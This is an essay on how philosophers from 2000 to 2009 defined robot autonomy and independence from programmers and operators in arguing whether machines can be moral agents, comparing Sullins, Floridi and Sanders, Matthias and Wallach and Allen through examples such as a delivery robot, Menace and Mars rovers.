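# Robot Autonomy as Independence from Programmers and Operators in Arguments about Moral Agency

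## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

A moral agent is something that can itself do right or wrong. Adult humans are the standard example. Between 2000 and 2009, several philosophers and computer scientists argued over whether a robot or a computer program could be a moral agent. Much of the argument depended on autonomy, meaning some independence from the people who build and run the machine. Participants disagreed about how much independence an agent needs, and they used "autonomy" in different senses, often without saying so.

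Suppose an employee of a courier firm loads a parcel into a delivery robot, sends the robot off and turns to other work, giving it no further commands. Over several weeks of deliveries, the robot's software has adjusted its driving to save time, and the robot now cuts close round the corners of buildings. The programmer who wrote the software did not foresee this habit. At one corner the robot runs into a woman and breaks her wrist. What would have to be true for the robot itself to have done wrong?

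In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) imagined an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's toy robot dog, which could learn new ways of walking. The dog finds by trial and error that galloping makes its battery last longer, gallops around the apartment and injures a small child. Matthias asked whether the manufacturer, the parents who switched the dog on, or nobody is to blame. He did not include the dog itself among the candidates, but other writers in the dispute were willing to.

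### Causing harm and being to blame for it

Blame requires more than causing harm. Nobody doubts that the delivery robot caused the injury, but a loose roof tile could have caused it too without doing anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. There must be a causal connection between the person and the outcome, which usually means that the person had some control over events. The person must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences. And the person must have chosen freely, without outside forces completely determining the choice.

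The two people in the story fit these conditions badly. Both contributed to what happened. The employee sent the robot out but knew nothing about the corners, while the programmer knew that the software would change the robot's driving in some way. A court would probably ask whether the programmer should have thought of pedestrians at corners. The robot easily meets the causal condition, but much of the writers' disagreement is about whether any machine can consider consequences, or choose in the sense that blame requires.

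Some writers require less for moral agency than for blame. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argued that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call a machine "accountable" for an act if it is the source of the good or evil in it, while "responsibility" also requires the right intentional states, such as meaning to do what one did. The delivery robot might then be a moral agent that did something bad, yet not be an appropriate target of blame. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, kept to an older and stricter notion, in which behaviour counts as action only when mental states cause it. One of those states must be an intending to act, which comes from the agent's freedom. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the robot is a moral agent while agreeing that it would be inappropriate to blame it.

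The woman with the broken wrist is a moral patient, meaning that others can harm or help her in a way that matters morally. Most adults are both agents and patients. Babies and animals are patients too, but most people would not call them agents, or would do so only with reservations. A robot might also be a patient. People would then need a good reason to destroy it, but that would not settle whether it can do wrong.

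"Person" is a more demanding term than "agent" and means, roughly, a being with the inner life and standing that adults grant one another. A simple argument against robot moral agency is that only persons can be moral agents and robots are not persons. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, accepted that robots were not persons but denied that a moral agent has to be one. He set three other conditions, of which autonomy is only the first. The robot must be significantly autonomous, its behaviour must make sense only if one ascribes to it some intention to do good or harm, and it must behave in a way that shows an understanding of its responsibility to some other moral agent.

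### Designers, operators and users

The literature does not always distinguish between a robot's designer, operator and user. The designer is anyone who specifies, programs or trains the machine. Many older papers use "programmer" for this role, and some use "manufacturer" to mean much the same. The operator puts the machine to work and directs or supervises it while it runs. The user is whoever uses it for their own purposes. A person using a hammer is both its operator and its user. The delivery robot's operator is the courier firm's employee, and both the firm and the customer waiting for the parcel might count as users.

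Matthias describes the settled way of dividing responsibility among these people for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what the machine does as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The operating manual transfers responsibility to the operator because it tells the operator what the machine will do, and so gives the operator control over it. Matthias uses the example of a candle, for which the "manual" is common knowledge. Someone who lights a candle in the normal way and burns the house down is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

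Sometimes no one deserves blame. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. The technician had too little control to deserve blame, and no one else deserves it either, so society treats the loss as an accident and spreads the cost. People accepted that some accidents were nobody's fault long before there were machines that learn, so failing to find a guilty human does not by itself show that the delivery robot is guilty.

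### Why a tool carries no blame

Autonomy became a criterion because most people already think about technology and harm using what Sullins calls the model of user, tool and victim. When a man hits his neighbour with a hammer, the hammer makes the injury possible, but the man is to blame. If a robot is a tool in the same sense, then everything moral about its behaviour belongs to its users and designers, and the robot at best advances other people's moral interests. Anyone who wants to count a robot as an agent has to show that it is more than a tool, and the obvious approach is to look for some way in which it does not depend on the people who would otherwise be using it.

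Robots that people steer from a distance do not meet the autonomy requirement. Sullins calls them telerobots, and his examples include deep-sea exploration robots, the Predator drone and NASA's Mars rovers. The operator supplies the intelligence and humans take part in all the major decisions, so the moral reasoning is human as well. If the courier's employee had been driving the robot by video link and joystick, no one would ask whether the robot did wrong. An autonomous robot, in the sense that roboticists use, makes at least some of the major decisions about its actions using its own programming. Examples range from a robot vacuum cleaner working out its path across a floor to an imagined robot nurse that weighs a patient's interests. A machine can also be autonomous at some times and not at others. Sullins adds that the robot must not be "temporarily behaving" as a telerobot, so a delivery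 robot that an employee takes over at every road crossing would not be a candidate for moral agency while the employee is driving.

Sullins thinks that the model of user, tool and victim was too simple even before there were robots. People have bred and trained dogs for human purposes for thousands of years, and he suggests that we can reasonably call a guide dog a technology. Yet when a guide dog works well, people praise both the trainer's skill and the dog. He offers two possible explanations. Anything that performs its function well may share in the value of what it helps to bring about. Or, more contentiously, the dog may have wants and a welfare of its own, and with them a modest claim to moral rights and possibly a few meagre responsibilities. A defender of the simple model could answer that people praise dogs out of affection or to train them, without making a moral judgment. Sullins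 also concedes that no robot of his day was as cognitively robust as a guide dog, or would be in the near future. The comparison still gives his view some support, since it shows that "tool" and "person" are not obviously the only two categories.

Johnson agrees with that much, but argues that computer systems are moral entities without being moral agents. On her account, designers build their intentions into a device so that it responds to certain inputs in certain ways, and users activate it for their own purposes. When harm results, designer, artifact and user have acted together, and all of them deserve moral scrutiny. If she is right, showing that a robot is more than a neutral tool does not show that it is an agent. Much of the evidence offered for its agency might fit a moral entity that is not an agent just as well.

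### The main contributions, 2000 to 2009

In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), Allen, Varner and Zinser asked whether a machine could compute what an ethical theory such as Kant's or Bentham's requires. In August 2004 Floridi and Sanders defined agency relative to the features an observer chooses to look at, and some quite simple software qualifies under their definition. Matthias argued the same year that the makers of learning machines cannot predict what their products will do and so cannot justly be held responsible for it, which leaves what he called a responsibility gap. Sullins set out his three requirements in December 2006, and Johnson argued the same year against treating computers as moral agents on their own. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf replied to Floridi and Sanders and asked whether a program that rewrites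 itself could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for it. In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach and Allen placed machines along two scales, one for autonomy and one for sensitivity to moral considerations, and treated the matter largely as an engineering task.

Opinions varied more than this sequence suggests, and Sullins reports several others. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that robots were not yet moral agents but might become so once they had beliefs about their own beliefs and desires about their own desires. Selmer Bringsjord, who programs robots himself, held that they never could, because a robot does only what its program has it do. Joseph Emile Nadeau argued that an action is free only if the agent has fully thought out the reasons for it, which only something that runs on a strictly logical theorem prover can do. He concluded that the first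 true moral agents on earth would be androids, since human brains contain no such prover.

### Independence from control, from prediction and from other people's rules

Sullins requires that a robot be "significantly autonomous from any programmers or operators of the machine". An operator can steer a robot, but a programmer usually cannot, because the programmer's work is over by the time the robot is in use. If independence means only that a given person is not steering, then every washing machine is independent of its programmer, and requiring independence from programmers rules out very little. Sullins uses roughly this modest sense, requiring that no one have direct control of the machine. Writers who want independence from the programmer to be a stricter condition need a further criterion, and two recur in the literature. One is that the programmer cannot predict what the machine will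 do, and the other is that the programmer did not supply the goals and rules it acts on.

A machine's independence from control is a matter of degree and depends on how much people control it while it runs. One can usually check for control by looking for a joystick, a radio link or a supervisor with a stop button. Even a simple device can be independent in this sense. Johnson discusses a landmine that soldiers bury during a battle and that kills a child many years later. No one is controlling the mine when the child steps on it, but its designer gave it its one rule of behaviour and knew exactly what it would do under that much weight. Johnson thinks it is a mistake to call the mine autonomous, because people deliberately made it independent and put it in the field.

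A machine is independent from prediction, relative to a given person, when that person does not know enough to predict what it will do. This kind of independence matters most to Matthias, although he often couples it with control, as when he writes that a manufacturer can no longer "predict or control" what a learning machine does in a given situation. But losing the ability to predict a machine does not always mean losing control of it. A programmer who wrote every rule in a chess program may still lose to it and be unable to say what it will play next. A robot that chose its route by an electronic coin toss would also surprise its programmer, but few people would call it an agent for that reason. Nor does being predictable make someone less of an agent, since a friend who always hands in lost wallets is predictable to those who know her and her honesty is still her own.

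The remaining kind of independence concerns the origin of a machine's goals and rules. Bringsjord's complaint about robots is about this kind of independence. Floridi and Sanders, on the opposite side, address it with a condition they call adaptability, the ability to change, through interaction, the rules by which one's state changes. The condition is hard to apply because a learning machine has rules on several levels. The delivery robot learned its way of taking corners on the street, without anyone writing it down. But the programmer supplied the procedure by which it learns such habits, and the firm supplied the aim of saving time. Johnson says of a similar program that even when it learns, it learns as its makers programmed it to learn. Whether the resulting habit should then be attributed to the machine or to its makers is one of the main points in dispute.

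The accident at the corner seems to involve all three kinds of independence at once, which is perhaps why such cases are so effective in argument. Small changes to the story separate them. If the programmer had run tests and found that the robot would clip a pedestrian about once in ten thousand deliveries, the employee would still not be steering and the robot would still have picked up the habit on the street, but the injury would no longer be much of a surprise. If the programmer had instead typed in the distance from the wall as a fixed number, without thinking about people coming the other way, the robot would be just as independent of the operator and the programmer just as surprised, but the robot would be following a rule that someone gave it.

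## Two minimal definitions of robot autonomy

Sullins deliberately defines robot autonomy so that quite simple machines can have it, and so do Floridi and Sanders. Sullins doubts that even human beings have what he calls radical autonomy, and Floridi and Sanders wanted to avoid the debate about free will. In each paper, autonomy is only one of three conditions. But the two definitions require independence from different things, and some machines satisfy only one of them.

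### No one in direct control

In the body of his article, Sullins says a robot must be significantly autonomous from its users as well as its programmers and operators. He uses "autonomous" in the engineering sense, meaning that the machine is "not under the direct control of any other agent or user". He says a robot that meets this condition has practical, independent agency.

Sullins then introduces "effective autonomy", which a robot has if it achieves its goals and tasks without anyone directly controlling it. The more adept the robot is, the more agency we can ascribe to it. Suppose that two delivery robots are equally free of direct control, but one delivers nineteen parcels out of twenty, while the other keeps getting stuck on kerbs and delivers five. The first robot has more effective autonomy and so, for Sullins, more agency.

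This definition is an odd measure of moral agency, since a clumsy pickpocket is as much a moral agent as a skilled one. It works better as a measure of how much a robot can do without help, because a robot stuck on the kerb needs someone to free it. The definition also does not specify who gave the robot its goals. Sullins describes agency in a footnote as self-motivated, goal-driven behaviour, but a robot can meet his autonomy condition while pursuing goals that are entirely someone else's.

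His second and third requirements are that the robot appears to intend good or harm and appears to have a responsibility to some other moral agent. It meets them if people need the ideas of intention and responsibility to make sense of its behaviour, as they might with a robot nurse caring for a patient, even if it has no real intentions or beliefs.

Sullins needs these further requirements because many things are free of direct control. He lists bacteria, animals, ecosystems, computer viruses, simple artificial life programs and simple robots. Once released, a computer virus copies itself from machine to machine without anyone directing it, perhaps very effectively. Sullins allows that such things might deserve moral consideration, but he denies that autonomy alone makes them responsible moral agents.

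Sullins is not entirely consistent about this. Just before giving the list, he writes that an autonomous machine has moral agency whenever its actions do moral good or harm. Taken alone, that sentence would make a computer virus that wipes a hospital's records a moral agent. The two passages are consistent if Sullins has two grades of moral agency in mind. The higher grade would carry rights and responsibilities like those of a capable adult, and the lower would require only autonomy and a morally significant effect. His conclusion supports this reading, where he calls even the modest robots of 2006 moral agents "of a sort".

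The phrase "any other agent" raises a difficulty when machines direct other machines. Suppose the courier firm has thirty robots and a dispatching program that sends each one to its destinations. If the program is an agent, then every robot is under another agent's control. Sullins responds by asking his three questions about the whole group, much as people do when several humans act together, and by assigning any praise or blame to the group.

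### A rover, a robot vacuum and a guide dog

Sullins's examples of telerobots include NASA's Mars rovers, but nobody steers these rovers while they are moving. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the communication delay makes that impossible. Human "drivers" on Earth study the terrain, sketch a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send the plan to the rover to carry out.

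Whether the Mars rovers are under direct control depends on what the phrase means. If it means control at the time of acting, no Mars rover is under direct control. If it also covers deciding beforehand what the machine will do, the rovers are under direct control, but so is any machine with a programmer, because a list of waypoints is a kind of short program. Sullins seems to need the broader reading for the rovers and the narrower one for autonomous robots. He could reasonably reply that the drivers send new instructions all the time and make all the major decisions, whereas a programmer writes general rules once, but that is a difference of degree.

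Newer rovers have moved along that scale. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rover's self-driving system evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres it travelled in its first Mars year. Opportunity, which was operating when Sullins was writing, set the previous record of 2.4 kilometres over its fourteen-year life. NASA JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* describes how Perseverance crossed a boulder field about half a kilometre wide. Planners mapped out the general route, and the rover handled the details on its own.

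According to NASA JPL, the planners also handed part of their job to a generative AI model in December 2025. The model chose the waypoints for two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, and engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them. People did not choose these waypoints, but the rover was no more independent than before, because the waypoints still came from Earth.

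Moral agency probably depends on who controlled the decision that caused the harm. The courier firm chooses its robot's destination, but the robot chooses its path around the corner. That path caused the woman's broken wrist, so the firm's control over the destination is weak evidence that the robot was a mere telerobot at that moment.

A robot vacuum is an easier case. Its owner presses a button and leaves the room, and the machine works out how to cover the floor, so it meets the autonomy requirement. If it covers the floor well, it also has effective autonomy. But if it knocks over a vase, we can explain what happened without mentioning an intention to do harm, so it fails Sullins's second requirement. He describes its decisions as "not terribly interesting philosophically".

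The guide dog, which Sullins uses to show that a technology can be more than a tool, does surprisingly badly on the same test. A blind person decides where to go, and the dog finds a way round the obstacles. Perseverance and its planners on Earth divide the work in much the same way. Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse a command to step into traffic, and a rover that stops at a dangerous slope does something similar. If only the amount of control counted, the dog and the rover would belong in the same category.

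Sullins's more contentious reason for crediting the dog is that it has wants and a welfare of its own, which he describes as an "autonomy" less robust than that of humans. This differs from the engineering sense of the word, which concerns control. A dog on a short lead still has wants of its own while someone is controlling it. A robot vacuum in an empty house is under nobody's control but, as far as anyone can tell, wants nothing. The comparison with the guide dog therefore relies on something closer to self-government, which Sullins's definition of autonomy three pages later leaves out.

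In a later revision of the paper, Sullins responds to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had complained that treating robots as moral agents needlessly complicates the question of who is responsible for immoral actions. Sullins thinks machines we would recognise as our moral equals are some way off. Until then, he would treat robots in police work and war like guard dogs, whose owners and operators get most of the praise or blame. A robot can therefore pass his autonomy test while its operator still gets most of the blame.

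### Levels of abstraction, states and transitions

Floridi and Sanders begin with the observer, imagining that we overhear three people discuss an object without naming it. A collector says it has had only one owner, someone who tinkers in his spare time says its engine is not the original, and an economist mentions the price of spare parts. The object is probably a car. Each speaker attends to some of its features and ignores the rest.

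They call a chosen feature an observable. Strictly, an observable is a variable with a declared range of values and a statement of which feature of the system it represents. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. If one level contains all the observables of another and more, it is the lower, or more concrete, of the two. For the delivery robot, a customer's level might contain only the robot's position and whether the parcel has arrived. An engineer's might add the sensor readings, stored settings and code.

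At a given level, a system's state is the set of values of its observables at one moment. A transition is a change from one state to another. It is external if it takes an input from the environment or yields an output; otherwise it is internal. Whether a transition is external can depend on the level. If an observer records a car's speed but not the position of the accelerator pedal, the car's acceleration to 60 miles an hour appears internal. A level may also omit whatever determines the next state, and the system then seems able to move from one state to any of several others.

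On a very broad view, an agent is anything that produces an effect on its surroundings. That would include earthquakes, so Floridi and Sanders add three conditions, all relative to a level of abstraction:

- Interactivity: the agent and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the agent can change its state without direct response to interaction, which means that it can perform internal transitions and must have at least two states.
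- Adaptability: the agent's interactions can change the transition rules by which it changes state.

"Autonomy" has a modest meaning here. Floridi's *The Ethics of Information* (2013), which restates the theory, includes a table with examples of the possible combinations, as they would appear to someone watching through a video camera for thirty seconds.

| Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Example |
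|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Rock |
| No | No | Yes | None given |
| No | Yes | No | Pendulum |
| No | Yes | Yes | Solar system |
| Yes | No | No | Postbox, mill |
| Yes | No | Yes | Thermostat |
| Yes | Yes | No | Juggernaut (a huge processional vehicle that crushes whatever is in its way) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alice, a human being |

A pendulum counts as autonomous because it keeps changing position while nothing visible acts on it. This doesn't undermine the theory, because a pendulum fails the other two conditions and so is not an agent. Some other rows of the table are harder to accept. The solar system is listed as adaptable but not interactive, although adaptability by definition requires interactions that change the rules. The thermostat is also listed as adaptable, but Floridi and Sanders describe a hospital thermostat, which reads the temperature and the patients' condition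 and controls a heater, as neither autonomous nor adaptable. The two classifications use different levels of abstraction, but it is hard to see how thirty seconds of video could show a thermostat changing its rules.

*Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) calls the examples particularly problematic and offers a fuller table of how the three conditions relate. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that the tentacles of an octopus satisfy all three. Most people would say that the octopus is the agent and the tentacle is a part of it, so if the argument is right, the conditions do not pick out agents in the ordinary sense. Floridi and Sanders might accept this result, since they already count companies as agents at a suitable level of abstraction, and a company has parts that are also agents.

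### Menace, a learning machine made of matchboxes

To explain adaptability, Floridi and Sanders use Menace (Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine), a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie built out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes a version that always plays first. It has a box for each of the 287 different positions that the opening player can face, counting rotations and mirror images as one. Each box holds coloured beads, and each colour stands for a square where Menace could play.

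To find Menace's move, a person takes the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. The beads run to the front, where a V-shaped partition catches the first one. The colour of that bead determines the move. The opponent replies, the person finds the box for the new position, and so on until the game ends.

Then the person adjusts the boxes used in that game. After a loss, the person removes the bead that determined the move from each box. After a draw, the person returns each bead to its box with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more. The first box starts with four beads for each of three openings (a corner, the middle of a side, and the centre), so each opening has a chance of one in three. Suppose Menace opens in the centre. A win raises the chance of opening there again to seven in fifteen, or about 47%. A draw raises it to five in thirteen,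 or 38%, and a loss lowers it to three in eleven, or 27%.

Michie made later moves count for more because a recent move probably contributes more to the result. Boxes for Menace's second move start with three beads of each colour, those for its third with two, and those for its fourth with one, so a single loss can remove a fourth move for good.

Floridi and Sanders say that after enough games Menace cannot lose. Michie, however, also wrote a computer version with a somewhat different system of rewards, and neither of two runs against an opponent that played at random produced infallible play. He thought this was almost certainly because the rewards and penalties were too strong, so the program settled too early on a way of playing. The philosophical point still holds, since a machine can change how it plays without ever playing perfectly.

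Floridi and Sanders look at Menace at three levels of abstraction. At the level of a single game, the observer sees the board after each turn and the final result, but not the boxes. Menace is interactive because it takes in the opponent's moves and responds with its own. Floridi and Sanders also count it as autonomous, apparently because the position on the board does not seem to determine its next move. This stretches their definition a little, since every move after the first follows a move by the opponent. Menace is not adaptable at this level because the observer cannot tell from one game whether its way of playing changes.

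At the level of a tournament, the observer sees a long series of games and their results. Using ordinary statistics, the observer can tell that Menace chooses differently in the same positions over time, so its rule appears to change with experience. Menace therefore meets all three conditions and is an agent at this level.

At the level of the whole system, the observer also sees the boxes, the beads and the written instructions for working them. Menace is still interactive and autonomous, but the rule that seemed to change turns out to be fixed. It is always to draw a bead from the right box and adjust the beads at the end of the game. Only the number of beads changes, and at this level the beads are part of Menace's state. Menace is therefore not adaptable at this level, so it is not an agent.

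This last verdict depends on counting the beads as state rather than as part of the rule. A box with seven gold beads out of fifteen could equally be called a rule for playing in that position, and a win has changed it. The restatement in *The Ethics of Information* allows for this reading, since it says that adaptability "may follow from the other two conditions" if an agent's transition rules are part of its visible internal state. That seems to describe Menace with its boxes open, yet the book denies on the same pages that Menace is adaptable in that case. The example would be more convincing with a way to decide which parts of a machine are its rules.

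Floridi and Sanders think that most modern software resembles Menace with its boxes closed. Users once had access to their programs' code, but companies now generally withhold it, so the appropriate level for a user is one that hides the code. A learning email filter is an agent at that level but not at one that includes its code. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf built their reply on this difference between what users and designers see. Other critics object that tying agency to a level makes it depend on the observer. Floridi and Sanders hold that the choice of level is not arbitrary, because people can compare levels and judge how well each suits a purpose.

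### H and W in the hospital

Floridi and Sanders move from agents in general to moral agents with a story about two entities, H and W, whom an observer watches through a security camera. Both respond to a patient in a hospital bed by recording facts about her health. They also make decisions, such as changing the room's temperature, without waiting for a stimulus, and they revise their procedures based on which treatments have worked or failed. H then kills the patient, while W cures her.

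Floridi and Sanders describe two agents, H and W, one a human being and the other a machine, without saying which is which. By their criterion, an action is morally qualifiable if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and an agent is a moral agent if and only if it is capable of such an action. Both H and W qualify. Floridi and Sanders argue that anyone who cannot tell the two apart from the camera footage should count machines as moral agents.

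Floridi and Sanders consider several versions of the objection that the camera doesn't record what matters, such as whether H meant to kill. If a critic says that a moral agent needs goals, Floridi and Sanders would add goal-directed behaviour to the list of observables, which the machine could also show. If the critic requires intentions, they answer that nobody has guaranteed access to another's mental states, even in the human case. If the critic requires freedom, they say that the machine could have acted differently had it chosen differently, and that it could have chosen differently because it is interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptable.

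The answer about goals is good. The answer about intentions is insufficient, because courts establish intentions from letters, motives and earlier conduct, without guaranteed access to a defendant's mind. H and W look alike on camera partly because the camera leaves out such evidence. The answer about freedom assumes that the machine chooses, which someone raising this objection would deny.

Floridi and Sanders take the objection that a machine cannot be responsible more seriously. They agree that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a machine, and answer the objection by distinguishing accountability from responsibility. Their human example is Oedipus, who tried not to kill his father and did not know that he was marrying his mother. He was not responsible for these evils, but he was still accountable as their source. They also mention search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives while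 playing what is for them a game. Floridi and Sanders count such a dog as a moral agent without giving it any responsibilities, whereas Sullins was willing to give a guide dog a few meagre ones.

Being accountable for something is close to causing it. Floridi and Sanders separate the two by requiring the source to be an agent. A falling roof tile cannot learn, so it is not an agent and is not accountable for the injury it causes. A sceptic will ask why the ability to learn should turn a cause into a moral agent if that ability brings no understanding of good or harm.

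Part of Floridi and Sanders's answer is that people can judge and correct a machine without blaming it. They propose setting a threshold, a limit on some measurable quantity, and calling an agent good as long as it stays within that limit. An email filter might be good if it misplaces no more than a certain percentage of messages. Even Menace could have a morality of this kind. If a company sold it in a computer game and easy victories would ruin sales, Menace would be "ethical" if it stopped losing after an agreed number of games. They suggest that an agent that exceeds its limit be repaired, disconnected from the network and, finally, deleted without a backup, steps that loosely parallel how people deal with human offenders.

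Human beings set these limits, and the email filter can be good or evil in this sense without recognising its limit or caring about it. That fits a theory of morality without minds, but it also means that a company could make an evil filter good by raising the permitted percentage, without changing anything in the filter.

### Where the definitions disagree

Sullins defines a robot as autonomous if no programmer, operator or user is directly controlling it. The definition in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* mentions no people except, implicitly, an observer. It requires the machine to have some independence from its environment, of which an operator is only one part.

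The two definitions give different results for a thermostat. Nobody directly controls it while it works, and it is very good at its one task, so it meets Sullins's autonomy condition about as well as the robot vacuum does. But it changes state only in response to its inputs, which is why Floridi and Sanders deny that the hospital thermostat is autonomous. They suggest that a future thermostat able to regulate its own operating criteria would be an agent.

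Sullins classes a remote-controlled robot as a telerobot, so it is not autonomous by his definition. For Floridi and Sanders, the answer depends on whether the observables include the radio signals. A passer-by who can see only the robot watches it turn left and right with nothing acting on it, so it is autonomous at the passer-by's level of abstraction. If the observer adds the radio signals, each turn becomes a response to an input, and the robot is no longer autonomous. Floridi and Sanders accept a similar change of verdict for a device whose colour changes in response to something unobserved. They count it as autonomous until the observer includes the cause.

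Floridi and Sanders also require learning, which Sullins does not. A robot nurse with fixed rules could in principle satisfy all three of Sullins's requirements if its behaviour were complex enough, but Floridi and Sanders would not count it as an agent at any level where its rules appear fixed. They would count an ordinary email filter that learns as a moral agent at the user's level. Sullins would probably say that the filter meets only his autonomy requirement, because we can explain why it misplaced a message without attributing to it good or evil intentions or a sense of duty towards the recipient.

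Floridi later wrote in *The Ethics of Information* that autonomy gives an agent some independence from its environment "and from those who build the agent". His example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He writes that its programmers were only indirectly responsible for the win, since it had learned from large numbers of games and they could not explain its play in the language of chess. But his definition of autonomy is the same as before, and it does not support adding independence from builders. A pendulum meets the definition because it changes state without direct response to interaction, yet its maker can explain its motion. The Deep Blue example is about learning and about what the programmers could explain, neither of which is part of his definition.

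The courier firm's delivery robot satisfies both definitions of autonomy. The employee has turned to other work, and a neighbour who watches the robot for several weeks sees it change direction without visible prompting and take corners more and more tightly. If the programmer now reads the code and stored settings, the robot is still autonomous by Sullins's definition, because reading the code does not steer the robot. For Floridi and Sanders, it is no longer adaptable, and so no longer an agent, at the programmer's level of abstraction. If the employee instead takes over by radio, the robot immediately stops being autonomous by Sullins's definition, but the neighbour, who cannot see the employee or the signal, has no reason to change their judgement of it.

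## Acting unaided and governing oneself

Sullins took his sense of "autonomous" from engineering, where the word describes a machine that acts for some time without a person's direct control (operational autonomy). Moral philosophers use the same word for people who govern themselves by ends and standards that they can examine, adopt and revise (moral autonomy). A robot vacuum has a good deal of operational autonomy and, as far as anyone can tell, no moral autonomy.

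### Working without supervision

Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, define autonomy in machines as the capacity to operate in the real world "without any form of external control, once the machine is activated". The machine must be able to do this for extended periods, but it need not do so in every area of its operation. They therefore credit the Predator drone with some autonomy, because it makes some navigation decisions itself, even though people decide whether to strike. Sullins classed the same aircraft as a telerobot because he was asking who makes the major decisions.

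The phrase "once the machine is activated" keeps a robot's programming from counting as external control. Without it, one could argue that no machine could ever be autonomous, because every program has a programmer and any robot running one is therefore under external control from the start. Lin and colleagues stipulate that programmers and designers are not part of the causal chain, even where the program fixes what the robot will do in given conditions, and they add that autonomy does not imply unpredictability. Their definition therefore does not require the independence from the programmer that many writers on robot agency wanted, and a robot that did exactly what its designer intended could still be fully autonomous.

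Lin and colleagues also consider a proposal by Patrick Hew, of Australia's defence science organisation, to measure autonomy by how long a system runs before it checks back with a human. A fully remote-controlled robot scores zero. A landmine, once armed, never checks back, so its autonomy is infinite. They think the measure is useless for ethics and that calling an unthinking object autonomous is incoherent. But their definition does not clearly exclude the mine, which operates for long periods without external control. They rely on the further requirement that a robot must "think", which is circular because they explain thinking partly as having some autonomy.

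Other definitions exclude the mine more directly. Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* quotes a computer science definition in which an autonomous machine follows a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings, without real-time human input. Under this definition, a self-driving car that can take many routes is autonomous, but a robot that can only follow one programmed route is not. Hakli and Mäkelä's *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* reports that AI researchers often include learning from experience as well. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) found no commonly accepted definition in the cognitive sciences or in artificial life, the field that tries to build lifelike systems. None of these engineering definitions requires a machine to be able to question its task.

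### Making one's own law

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law". Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), called a will autonomous when it is a law to itself. On his account, a person acts on a maxim, a principle stating what she is doing and why, and she can ask whether she could will that everyone act on it. If she could not, she has to reject the maxim, and nobody else needs to forbid it. Kant contrasted this with a will that takes its principle from elsewhere, such as a desire or another person's command. Kant's shopkeeper charges everyone a fair price, but only because it is good for business.

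The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gave a less demanding definition of autonomy. In a passage that Hakli and Mäkelä quote, he describes it as the capacity to "reflect critically upon one's first-order preferences and desires" and either identify with them or change them in the light of higher-order values. A smoker who wants a cigarette can also ask whether she wants to keep that desire, and if she doesn't, she can try to get rid of it. Dworkin's definition does not require her to consult a universal law, and her higher-order values might be quite selfish.

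Philosophers also use "autonomy" for several related things. Hakli and Mäkelä cite Joel Feinberg, who distinguished four: the capacity to govern oneself, actually doing so, an ideal of character, and the right to govern oneself. The capacity matters most for moral agency. People blame a bully who has never examined his values, provided that he could have.

Hakli and Mäkelä tell a story about a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's beliefs and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing, he grows uncomfortable, questions the army's aims and his own, gives up nearly all his former commitments and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether anyone could even imagine a robot changing in the same way, for example by growing bored with factory work and taking up mathematics. The mercenary may never have needed supervision, but his change of life depended on his ability to judge the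 standards he had been living by.

A person can also have moral autonomy with very little operational autonomy. A new recruit whose sergeant dictates her every movement during a drill can still refuse an order to hit another recruit because she judges it wrong. A remote-controlled robot cannot refuse an order for that reason, and neither can a robot vacuum, although nobody is steering it.

### Wallach and Allen's two scales

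Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* charts technology on two axes, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations. A hammer is at the bottom of both. An autopilot is fairly high on the autonomy axis, since it can fly an aircraft for hours with little help, but it has almost no sensitivity to moral considerations as such. MedEthEx, a program by Michael and Susan Anderson, is the reverse. As Formosa and Ryan describe it, the program can advise doctors on weighing a patient's privacy against a duty of care. It handles moral considerations within one narrow field, but the doctor decides what to do.

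Wallach and Allen describe three stages of machine morality. At the stage of operational morality, designers and users have full control over the machine's values. The designers anticipate the situations the machine will meet and program a suitable response to each. For example, engineers might limit how steeply an autopilot banks a plane for the passengers' comfort, but the autopilot itself contains only a limit on an angle. At the stage of functional morality, the machine can itself assess moral considerations and respond to them. Full moral agency is the third stage. In a later talk for the Carnegie Council, Wallach said that he tries to play it down as speculative because so many thresholds come before it.

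Wallach gives the example of a robot that brings medicine to an elderly person at home, who may refuse to take it. If the designers foresaw refusals and programmed the robot to call a nurse, the robot has operational morality. If the robot weighs the patient's right to refuse against the danger of missing that particular dose, it has at least a limited functional morality. Lin and colleagues, who draw on Wallach and Allen's book, argue that designers will need the second approach as robots gain autonomy and enter surroundings too complex to anticipate.

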